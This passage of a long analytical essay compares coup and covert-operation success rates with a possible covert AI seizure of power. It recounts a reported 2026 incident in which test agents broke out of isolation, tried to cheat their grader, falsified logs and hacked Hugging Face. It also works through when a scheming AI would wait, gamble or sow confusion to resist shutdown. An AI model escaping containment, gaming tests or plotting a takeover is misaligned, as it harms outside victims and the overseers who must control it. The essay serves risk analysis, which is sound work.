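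Each change made to protect the secret weakened the operation or removed a means of escape, even though the secret was already out. The task force's warning in November suggests that the plan was too weak even before Kennedy cut it back. Supporters of the operation have often blamed its failure on the cancelled air strike. A second strike might have let the exiles hold the beach for longer, but Castro had tens of thousands of soldiers and militiamen, and his police had rounded up thousands of suspected opponents.

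### Plots to kill

The Senate's Church Committee found concrete evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965. Some never got past planning. One, which relied on American gangsters with contacts in Cuba, reportedly twice got as far as sending people to kill him. None of the plots harmed him. In 1975 Castro gave an American senator a list of 24 attempts that he blamed on the CIA. The agency replied that it had nothing to do with 15 of them, and that it had worked with some of the people named in the other nine, but not to kill him.

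The American public heard little about these plots for years, although the FBI knew of the gangsters' role by 1961 and the CIA told Attorney General Robert Kennedy about it in 1962. Publicity therefore did not cause the plots to fail. The gangsters and their contacts had their own interests, and at least one of the Cubans the CIA recruited lost his nerve or his access to Castro. The committee also investigated plots involving four other leaders, and concluded that no foreign leader had died because of an assassination plot initiated by American officials. The CIA had plotted to kill Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but his Congolese and Belgian enemies killed him.

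The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected a much larger set of cases for their 2009 paper *Hit or Miss?*. They found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 (20%) killed the leader. The rate was about 24% among the roughly 250 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. Few of the attackers worked for a foreign state, so these figures do not measure what intelligence services can do, but they suggest that even an attacker who gets close enough to strike usually fails.

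Jones and Olken treat whether an assassination attempt succeeds as mostly luck, because little about the country or its leader predicted the outcome. They could therefore compare successful and failed attempts almost as if the outcomes had been assigned at random. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed, while killing a democratic leader made no clear difference. Their data leave out most plots that ended before anyone struck, which would include several of the eight against Castro.

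### Secrets that held until the strike

Other long-prepared operations stayed secret for as long as necessary. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people, including two children, and wounded about 3,000. Israel had sabotaged the devices and arranged for Hezbollah to buy them. Former Israeli agents later said Hezbollah had started buying the radios about ten years earlier.

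On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, with drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. The lorry drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying.

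Both operations had problems. Officials told reporters that Israel set off the pagers earlier than planned because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover them. One of the Ukrainian lorries reportedly caught fire before it reached its target. But the other devices and lorries still worked, so neither plan needed every part to succeed. The plans also didn't require anyone to change sides, only that Hezbollah's members carry their pagers and the Russian bombers stay where they were.

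The Ukrainian and Israeli operations also needed a different kind of secrecy from the CIA's. The United States wanted to hide its role in Guatemala and Cuba indefinitely, whereas Ukraine announced its part on the day of the attack, and Israel's prime minister acknowledged Israel's within two months. Hiding preparations for years is hard, but the planners did not have to explain away the attacks afterward.

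These famous cases are a biased sample, because a sabotage plan that came to nothing would probably have stayed secret. The same services also fail. In Jordan in 1997, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, poisoned Khaled Mashal, a leader of the Palestinian movement Hamas. The Jordanians caught two of the agents, and Israel had to supply the antidote and release Hamas's founder from prison.

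### Venezuela, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the United States supported Juan Guaidó's failed call for Venezuela's army to overthrow President Nicolás Maduro. The following year about 60 Venezuelan dissidents and a few American contractors tried to land by sea and capture Maduro, but Venezuelan forces quickly intercepted them. The US government denied any direct role in the attempted landing.

The government acted more openly in 2025. It sent warships and about 10,000 troops to the region, and on 15 October President Donald Trump said publicly that he had authorised covert CIA action, according to Small Wars Journal's *Venezuela* (2026). Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, responded that he had given up deniability, the main advantage of covert action. They expected an attempt at regime change to go badly, partly because Maduro had protected himself thoroughly against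 a coup.

On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Maduro and his wife. The United States did not hide its role, but unlike the 2019 plan, the raid did not depend on the Venezuelan army changing sides. Stein (2026), in *Regime Change in Venezuela*, attributes the ease of such missions to the nightly raids that American forces had carried out in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Whether this proves Downes and O'Rourke wrong depends on what the raid was for. Hare writes in The Conversation that it fell short of full regime change because Maduro's coalition stayed in place under his longtime ally Delcy Rodríguez. The US government then tried to repeat its success elsewhere, most notably in the war with Iran that began on 28 February. An analysis in War on the Rocks cites the instability that followed as a reason to doubt that it can.

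### Capability, weakness and aim

The two attempts to capture Maduro by force show most clearly that capability matters. Sixty dissidents in boats failed where American special forces succeeded. Years of practice and preparation also helped Israel and Ukraine carry out plans that a small group could hardly have attempted.

Capability mattered much less when the plan needed other people to cooperate. The CIA had roughly the same money and training in Italy and Albania, but many Italians already wanted the party it supported to win, while few Albanians wanted the exiles it backed. In Iran it could use officers, clergy and merchants who had turned against Mosaddegh, but in Cuba it found no comparable group still at liberty. For operations of this kind, the target's weakness predicts the result better than the operator's skill. The effect of a weak target is hard to separate from the effect of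 a modest aim, though, because the easiest targets were friendly states where the United States mostly wanted things to stay as they were.

Aims beyond removing someone were the hardest to achieve. The reviewers in the roundtable report that governments installed by the United States were no more likely than others to vote with it at the United Nations or to trade more with it. Downes and O'Rourke found that nearly half of the leaders whom foreign powers put in office, openly or covertly, were later removed by force. The Shah lasted 25 years after the coup in Iran, longer than most, but the revolution that overthrew him in 1979 brought to power a government far more hostile to the United States than Mosaddegh's had been.

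## Which causes of failure an AI would share

The CIA rarely overthrew a government when its plan needed people to change sides, whatever money and training it had. An AI system that could run many copies of itself might not need anyone to change sides. That would weaken premise 3 of the fragility argument, that a covert AI power seizure is the same kind of plan as a coup. It also matters for premise 2, that plots fail from causes that skill does not remove, because some of those causes may affect only people. Until recently, there was little besides theory to use in comparing AI plots with human ones. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents (copies of an AI model that work through tasks on their own) cooperated for days in ways their developer had not intended.

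### The incident of July 2026

To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July, each in a closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

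On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software service the agents shared, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got deep into its internal systems. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

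The agents were trying to pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about how OpenAI scored the answers. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were trying to take power from people, and the agents rarely tried to deceive anyone. The incident is therefore good evidence about how AI agents cooperate, but only indirect evidence about plots.

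The investigation had limits. The three investigators, two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, studied almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

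### Accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for accomplices. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, as the gunners did in Lisbon in 1974. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup almost alone. The head of an AI company might also build systems with a secret loyalty. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to others they helped design, and an army might eventually buy some of them.

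The plotters in these scenarios are people using AI, not an AI acting for itself. But Forethought notes that the plotters' AI systems could secretly have other aims, in which case the coup might succeed only until the systems took power for themselves.

Both dangers depend on people first handing these jobs to machines. Forethought expects competition to push armies into doing so despite their caution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect institutions to move slowly where mistakes are serious, and to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in lesser roles. If they are right, an AI system that wanted power would start in a routine post, as Pandolfo Petrucci did in Siena, and spend years doing minor work under supervision. That would give people time to notice a problem, though a system that behaved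 well only to win promotion would still be promoted.

Until machines do the work of soldiers, an AI system would have the same problem as the plotters of July 1944, who needed troops that answered to somebody else. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin uses the 1973 Chilean coup to show how quickly an established government can lose control to a powerful group with different aims. Chin thinks an AI agent might one day organise something similar from a distance, perhaps with few detectable signs beforehand. The analogy is weak because Chile's generals had regiments to command and the coup gave plenty of warning, including a failed revolt in June. The coup better illustrates what could happen once an AI system controlled the forces that a government relies on.

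Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. Under these rules, a would-be ruler would again have to win over forces that answered to other people.

The agents of July 2026 depended on things that people controlled, even though they had no human accomplices. They got into Hugging Face with passwords and access keys that users had left in public, and they worked partly from a computer that belonged to someone else's project. They lost access when Hugging Face cancelled the keys.

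### Betrayal

Machiavelli's limit of three or four people assumes that each might have a reason to sell the secret. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may also have the same aims. If they do, ten thousand copies could keep a secret as if they were one conspirator. A plot involving several companies' models would still need agreement among only a handful of parties.

The July incident gives this idea some support. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that nobody was told would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or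 less than one in a thousand. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1% or the agents did not decide independently.

But the agents had no obvious way to report anything. One wrote that there was no user to notify, and others treated reporting as somebody else's job or posted warnings on the message board instead. Companies could test whether agents would report if they had a simple way to contact a person.

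The agents did not all act alike. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another, which had found the keys that let the agents into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. Similar training could also help the defenders. If a company managed to train a model to report plots, nearly every copy might do so, and recruiting even a few would be dangerous for the plotters.

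An AI accomplice can also give a plot away unintentionally. Each agent's written reasoning went into a log, much as Nixon's conversations went onto tape. Agents falsified log entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently all as small tests, and the investigators found no case before 14 July of an agent rewriting its earlier history. A more capable system might manage to rewrite its history, or might plan without writing its reasoning down.

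Even an honest AI informer might do little good. Developers can train a model to say that a conspiracy exists or that none does, so its word alone would prove very little. If several AI systems accused one another, people who could no longer follow the systems' work would have trouble telling which to believe.

### Fear and hesitation

An AI system does not face prison, and a copy that fails may lose only its own task. Under the launch rule for coups, plotters with little to lose should act even when their chances are poor. An AI system might still have something at stake, since its developers can shut it down or retrain it. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running the research model and locked it away.

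Some agents still hesitated. Several experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task for the benefit of the rest, and other agents recruited volunteers, looking for those that had little computing budget left or already considered their own task lost. One such agent promised to take part, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. When a recruiter reminded it of its promise, it weighed its unused budget against fairness to the others in its reasoning, then apparently agreed. Nobody knows whether an agent can feel fear, but the delay had the same effect as a frightened person's would. The recruiters' choice of volunteers also fits the launch rule.

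Agents also waited to see whether the attack would work. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours more than 90% were. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The commanders in Singh's theory of coups behave in much the same way. Agents with a shared message board can make this shift much faster than garrisons that have to wait for a radio broadcast. But the agents risked very little by joining, so the incident does not show how they would behave if they stood to lose something by backing the losing side.

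### Slow and garbled messages

In July 1944 one vague telephone message left the generals in Berlin unsure for hours whether to act. The agents of July 2026 sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and every agent could read the board. A coordinator agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also worked out rules for claiming jobs, calling a halt and vetoing proposals.

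Faster messages did not prevent misunderstandings. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. After that, some agents began signing their messages with a code others could check, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking it. Another agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Agents also overwrote one another's work. A group that can act within seconds can act on a mistake before anyone corrects it, which is the tight coupling Perrow described.

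The heavy traffic also drew attention. An earlier group of agents had used the same service as a message board in June, and on 4 July they overloaded it and it stopped working. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted the investigation in which OpenAI found that the agents had broken into the service.

### Steps that nobody can rehearse

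Most coup plotters get only one attempt, but an AI system can practise many of the steps in its plan. In July, agents could try a risky step on one copy while the others watched, and if the step failed, one agent lost its task. When an agent vanished after an experiment, the rest warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes received a reward during training after getting round the limits of its environment. The model did this more often as training continued. OpenAI had not meant to teach this behaviour, but by July the agents had habits that would be useful to a conspirator.

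The agents still could not rehearse the step that mattered most to them, which was handing in an answer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the test's tasks without doing the work. But they had concluded from a published paper about the test that a program would inspect their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a program. The agents could not find this out, because handing in an answer ended an agent's run and it could not report back to the others. Some volunteers arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished, but the investigators saw only fragments come back.

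The board therefore spent most of the next few days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. More than a thousand agents had read the same paper the same way. A group of people might have made the same mistake, but copies of one model are especially likely to make it, and adding more copies will not help if they all reason alike.

An AI that planned to take power would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. It could practise breaking into computers or persuading people, but it could not see how governments and armies would respond to an open attempt to take control without making one. It could simulate their responses, though the simulation would contain any mistakes in its understanding of them.

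### Chance

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Nobody has explained why. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, since none had discussed running out of budget together. The attack then dwindled, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

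For the agents, this was an accident like the one that ruined Belanti's ambush, when his target stopped to talk to a friend. It was worse in one respect because the agents were software. Agents that run on one company's machines can all disappear in the same minute, which seldom happens to human conspirators in different cities, so backups on those machines give little protection.

Skill did not help the agents predict when their environments would restart. The restarts had been coming without warning, and some agents tried to work out when the next would happen. They found patterns in a handful of cases, but the predictions that the investigators checked were wrong. Barak and Edelman argue that a far more capable forecaster gains little beyond a certain horizon. Their argument would apply to a system that had to predict crowds and garrisons, which are harder to study than a computer that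 keeps restarting.

But accidents may do less damage to an AI system's plans. The agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the shared service. It is still true that skill does not remove chance (premise 2), but a plot whose members can be replaced within minutes can survive many more accidents than Stauffenberg's could.

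### Opponents who respond

People noticed the agents' activity several times before they understood it. Agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared service on 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the agents' message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline, fixed the weakness they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents, and by the next day the agents had built a new board.

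Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a separate alarm led OpenAI's staff back to the shared service, and they found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys, it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruders.

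OpenAI identified the attackers on 20 July, nine days after they broke into Hugging Face and 55 days after its staff first saw agents using a message board. As in the Moussaoui case, some staff had the right facts much earlier, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what those facts meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The article adds that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing.

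The agents went undetected for this long while making little effort to hide from people, since they aimed most of their deception at the imaginary checking program. A system that tried to hide from people might last longer. But side effects such as an overloaded service and a victim's alarms exposed the agents, and a system that was hiding would also find these hard to avoid if it needed other people's computers.

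Barak and Edelman expected that people facing a scheming AI would have capable AI tools of their own, and Hugging Face did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted alarm system with spotting the intrusion, and says that AI agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model it could run itself. Such tools are useful only while they work for the defenders, and the investigators at OpenAI had to rely on a model that had joined the attack.

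Opponents also learn from a failed attempt, and later AI systems may too, since their training data could include accounts of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. OpenAI cut its test environments off from the shared service on 20 July, 15 days after first finding agents in control of the service.

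## What coup success rates say about a covert seizure of power by an AI

The last step of the fragility argument is a forecast that a covert AI power seizure would probably fail, or that people would notice it in time. Basing that forecast on past success rates requires deciding which kinds of past attempt the AI case resembles, and the rates differ widely between kinds.

| Past attempts | Success rate | An AI system would be in a similar position if |
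|---|---|---|
| Coups by elite officers | 76% | people had already put it in charge of armed forces or vital services |
| Coups by combat officers | 29% | it worked inside important institutions without running them |
| American covert regime change | 39% | it worked from outside, through people it paid or persuaded |
| American support for armed dissidents | 11% | its human allies had to fight a government |

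An AI system could also move from one row to another as people gave it more to do, so the rate that applies this year might not apply in five years.

### Why each comparison is weak

Coup-makers start with weapons and positions, and even the Portuguese captains commanded soldiers. In Capozza's model, a plotter's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so extra people with none of these add nothing. An AI system's most obvious advantage is numbers, because one company's computers can run thousands of copies. In this model, the copies would have no weight until people put them in charge of something or they broke into a system, as the agents of July 2026 broke into Hugging Face.

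A coup also seizes only one state. Chile's officers needed nothing from Argentina or Brazil except that they not intervene. If an AI system seized one government, the others would still have armies and good reason to use them. If it had to seize five governments, with an independent 50% chance of success in each, it would succeed in all five about 3% of the time. Its real chances might be better, because the same software flaw could exist in all five countries, or control of one powerful state could be enough.

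Coup-makers also need other people to accept the result. Officials have to go back to work, and foreign governments have to deal with the new rulers. The AI takeover that Paul Christiano warned of in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 would be far harder to achieve than holding a presidential palace for seven days. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

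But an AI system might need fewer willing followers than a general does. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that it could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. If a government tried to shut it down, it could also create so much confusion that ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. In Singh's theory, plotters have to convince officers that they are winning. An AI system that didn't need officers would only have to keep its opponents from agreeing on what was happening. The Moscow committee failed to prevent such agreement when state television showed Yeltsin on his tank.

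### Carlsmith's framework

The launch rule sets the lowest acceptable chance of success at (L − S) / (G + L), where G is the gain from winning, L the loss from failing and S the loss from doing nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a similar rule in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) for AI systems that make plans, care about outcomes in the world, and look far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Such a system compares its best takeover plan with its best alternative, and the result depends on five factors.

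In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explains the five factors with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to live on the run afterwards. Her *satisfaction* is how much she likes her job and salary. Her *ambition* is how much she wants the money, given the life she would have to lead. Her *inhibition* is how much she minds lying and stealing to get it. Her *failure aversion* is how much she dreads getting caught. The fifth factor is her chance of success, which she estimates at one-half.

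In the launch rule, G corresponds to ambition minus inhibition, L to failure aversion, and S to the negative of satisfaction, because someone who likes the present loses nothing by leaving things alone. The match is rough because inhibition also applies to attempts that fail, since a thief who fails has still lied along the way.

Carlsmith uses the framework to show how much the older arguments about AI takeover, such as those of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depend on the single premise that an AI system will be so capable that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. Aversion to failure would hardly deter such a system, because it would not fail, and inhibitions would hardly deter it either, because it could find a route that violates none of them. Even a slight preference for being in control would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

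The conclusion no longer follows so easily if success is uncertain. Bostrom imagined an AI system that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be sure it has. Suppose such a system is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, that a takeover would make it certain, and that people would destroy the paperclip after a failed attempt. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Carlsmith argues that between this case and one where the AI is all-powerful, nobody can predict whether a system will try without looking at its particular motives and options. People can therefore make an attempt less attractive by changing either.

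Readers of the 2024 essay disagreed about S, the value of the peaceful alternative in the launch rule. One argued that even an AI system with alien aims would usually do better by selling its services and buying what it wanted, since wars are wasteful, other AI systems would resist, and a plot could leak while the system was recruiting partners. Another thought that an AI system would value any peaceful arrangement at close to zero, because its aims would hardly overlap with people's. If G and L both equal 1, a system that values peace at 0.5 needs a 75% chance of success to justify an attempt, while one that values it at zero needs 50%.

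The reader who favoured trade conceded that the argument did not cover people lawfully handing control to AI systems over time. Coup data don't cover this either, for the same reason they leave out rulers who rose as Petrucci did.

### Waiting and rushing

An AI system that loses little by waiting should hold out for high odds of success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that a system fearing shutdown would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. Suppose G and L both equal 1 and the system's present situation is worth 0.9, so S is −0.9. It should then wait until its chance of success reaches (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 95%. Nearly all attempts by systems like this would succeed, so the 50% rate for coups would badly understate the danger.

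This requires a system that judges its own chances well. The agents of July 2026 spent days trying to defeat a checking program that did not exist, so at least some current systems would not judge their chances well.

A system that expects its developers to replace or retrain it has little to lose by trying. If that outcome is 0.9 times as bad for it as a failed attempt, the lowest chance of success at which it would try is (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 5%. Lieutenant Colonel Souper was in much the same position when he led the tank revolt in Santiago. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* makes this argument about AI systems of roughly human ability. Their developers may discard them after testing, so they have little time to act, and the gain from success may be large enough to justify an attempt that will probably fail.

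Some systems might also try because they are bad at judging odds. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a forum post named after a video-game player who charged in before his team was ready, argues that some individuals at every known level of intelligence sometimes behave foolishly. If so, the first attempts will come from faulty systems.

The launch rule also suggests that improving a plotter's alternatives could discourage desperate attempts. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating misaligned AI systems for revealing themselves while they are still too weak to take over. It predicts that stronger systems would refuse, as the launch rule implies for any plotter whose odds are already good.

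If some AI systems were desperate or faulty and others were patient, people would at first see only the desperate and faulty ones, which would try to seize power early and mostly fail. The patient ones would do nothing unusual, so a list of failed AI plots would be a poor guide to what they could do. Christiano points out that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so tests might not reveal the patient ones either.

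### Taking away the human causes of failure

Some causes of failure, such as fear of prison, may affect only people. To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of all coups fail, and that the causes fall into two groups of equal weight that strike independently. One group is peculiar to humans and the other is not. A plan has to survive both, and

0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5

so its chance of surviving each group is about 71%. If an AI system does not face the human causes, its chance of success rises from 50% to 71%.

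The 71% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the human share of the hazard, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Removing the human causes raises the success rate to 59% if they make up a quarter of the total hazard and to 84% if they make up three-quarters. Removing half of the hazard raises the combat officers' rate from 29% to 54% and the elite officers' rate from 76% to 87%.

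The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Braver generals would probably have made little difference on 20 July 1944, because their caution depended on Hitler being alive. An AI system would also face causes of failure that human plotters don't, such as thousands of copies making the same mistake or one company switching them all off at once. If these added as much hazard as the human causes had contributed, its chance of success would fall back to 50%.

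If Capozza is right about when plotters launch coups, better odds might lead to more attempts rather than a higher success rate. The 71% figure applies only to a system that acts when human plotters would have acted.

### Many attempts

An individual plot with a 5% chance will almost certainly fail, but people might have to face a long series of them. If twenty AI systems each tried once, independently and with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

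1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A defender who stops 95% of attempts would more likely than not lose to one of the twenty.

This result also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the defences have a serious flaw that gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, and that without the flaw no attempt can succeed. Each attempt still has a 5% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is only about 10%.

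Failures may also alert the defenders. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading people to shut down every such system permanently, the chance of at least one success falls from 64% to 33%. If each has a 30% chance, it falls to 15%. The danger of repeated attempts therefore depends largely on how people respond to the first few.

### Whether failed attempts work as warnings

Human rulers often respond to a failed coup. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, study how dictators concentrate power in their own hands afterward. The next plotters then face a different government from the one the first group attacked.

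A failed uprising can warn a government, but it can also mislead one, as it did Allende and Caetano shortly before their governments fell. Both cases are well known because successful coups followed. Where a government made good use of its warning, there was no second coup to study, so these two cases can't show how often failed uprisings mislead governments.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubt that people would make good use of a warning about AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", meaning that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that humanity survived would come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to help make a biological weapon,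 for example, companies might argue that they needed to build stronger AI quickly to defend against such attacks.

They also compare AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could trace the probable cause and redesign the craft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

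The July 2026 incident supports part of this, since OpenAI restarted its tests within days of finding agents in control of the shared service. But investigators later found out what most of the attackers were trying to achieve, which is closer to the Apollo inquiry than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead one to expect. The investigators did not explain what in the model's workings produced the behaviour.

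Their claim about superintelligence is harder to check. It follows from the launch rule if the system is patient and judges its odds well, but a system that expected a rival to replace it next month might still gamble.

### Forecasts of AI takeover

None of the best-known forecasts relies on coup rates. MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote in 2025 that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's (full argument in Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 35–40% chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to the interview summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

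Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano's warning attracted attention partly because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and safely. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and in that case he thought the risk of takeover was significantly above 10%. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out, then billions of copies take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

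A forecast like this combines several probabilities. Somebody has to build a system that is capable enough, the system has to try, and the attempt has to succeed:

P(takeover) = P(built) × P(tries, given built) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

Coup success rates bear mainly on the last of these. If all the risk in Christiano's estimate comes from superintelligence, then a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence imply a risk above 30% once it exists. If attempts succeeded half the time, a system would have to attempt a takeover more than 60% of the time for the risk to be that high.

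Critics of such forecasts dispute different parts of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be slow to give AI systems the access that would make them dangerous, Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence would win a long strategic contest, and the reader who favoured trade doubts that an AI system would try. The coup record most supports Barak and Edelman, since the CIA's money and training rarely brought down a hostile government. But the CIA was not far more intelligent than the governments it attacked. Christiano expects humans to have very little chance of competing with superintelligence, and no coup or covert operation has involved so large a gap in intelligence.

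### What the rates can rule out

The historical rates rule out the claim that secret plans with many steps almost never work, since even the lowest rate in the table at the start of this section is 11%. If an AI system makes one attempt, multiplying that rate by Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence would cap the risk of takeover within a year at about 4%. The elite officers' rate would cap it at about 25%. A 4% chance of losing control of the world would still be very serious, so the rates cannot justify ignoring the danger even if the system is no better at plotting than human rebels.

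Coup success rates cannot set a lower limit on the risk of a covert seizure of power by an AI, because the AI may never attempt one. They also cannot set an upper limit for a system that can try many times, or one whose abilities far exceed those of past plotters. They are more informative about AI systems of roughly human ability with limited access. Carlsmith thinks such systems could help people make later, stronger ones safe, so it is important to know whether they would plot instead.

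The evidence is mixed on whether people would notice a plot in time. About three in four known coup plots reached open action, but only about one in five of the terrorist plots that Strom and colleagues studied did. One likely reason for the gap is that coup-makers often belong to the institutions that should stop them, while terrorists rarely do. Carlsmith expects that restricting a superintelligent system's options will take a great deal of work by other advanced AI systems, which could join a plot. If so, AI plotters would be in a position more like that of coup-makers than of terrorists.
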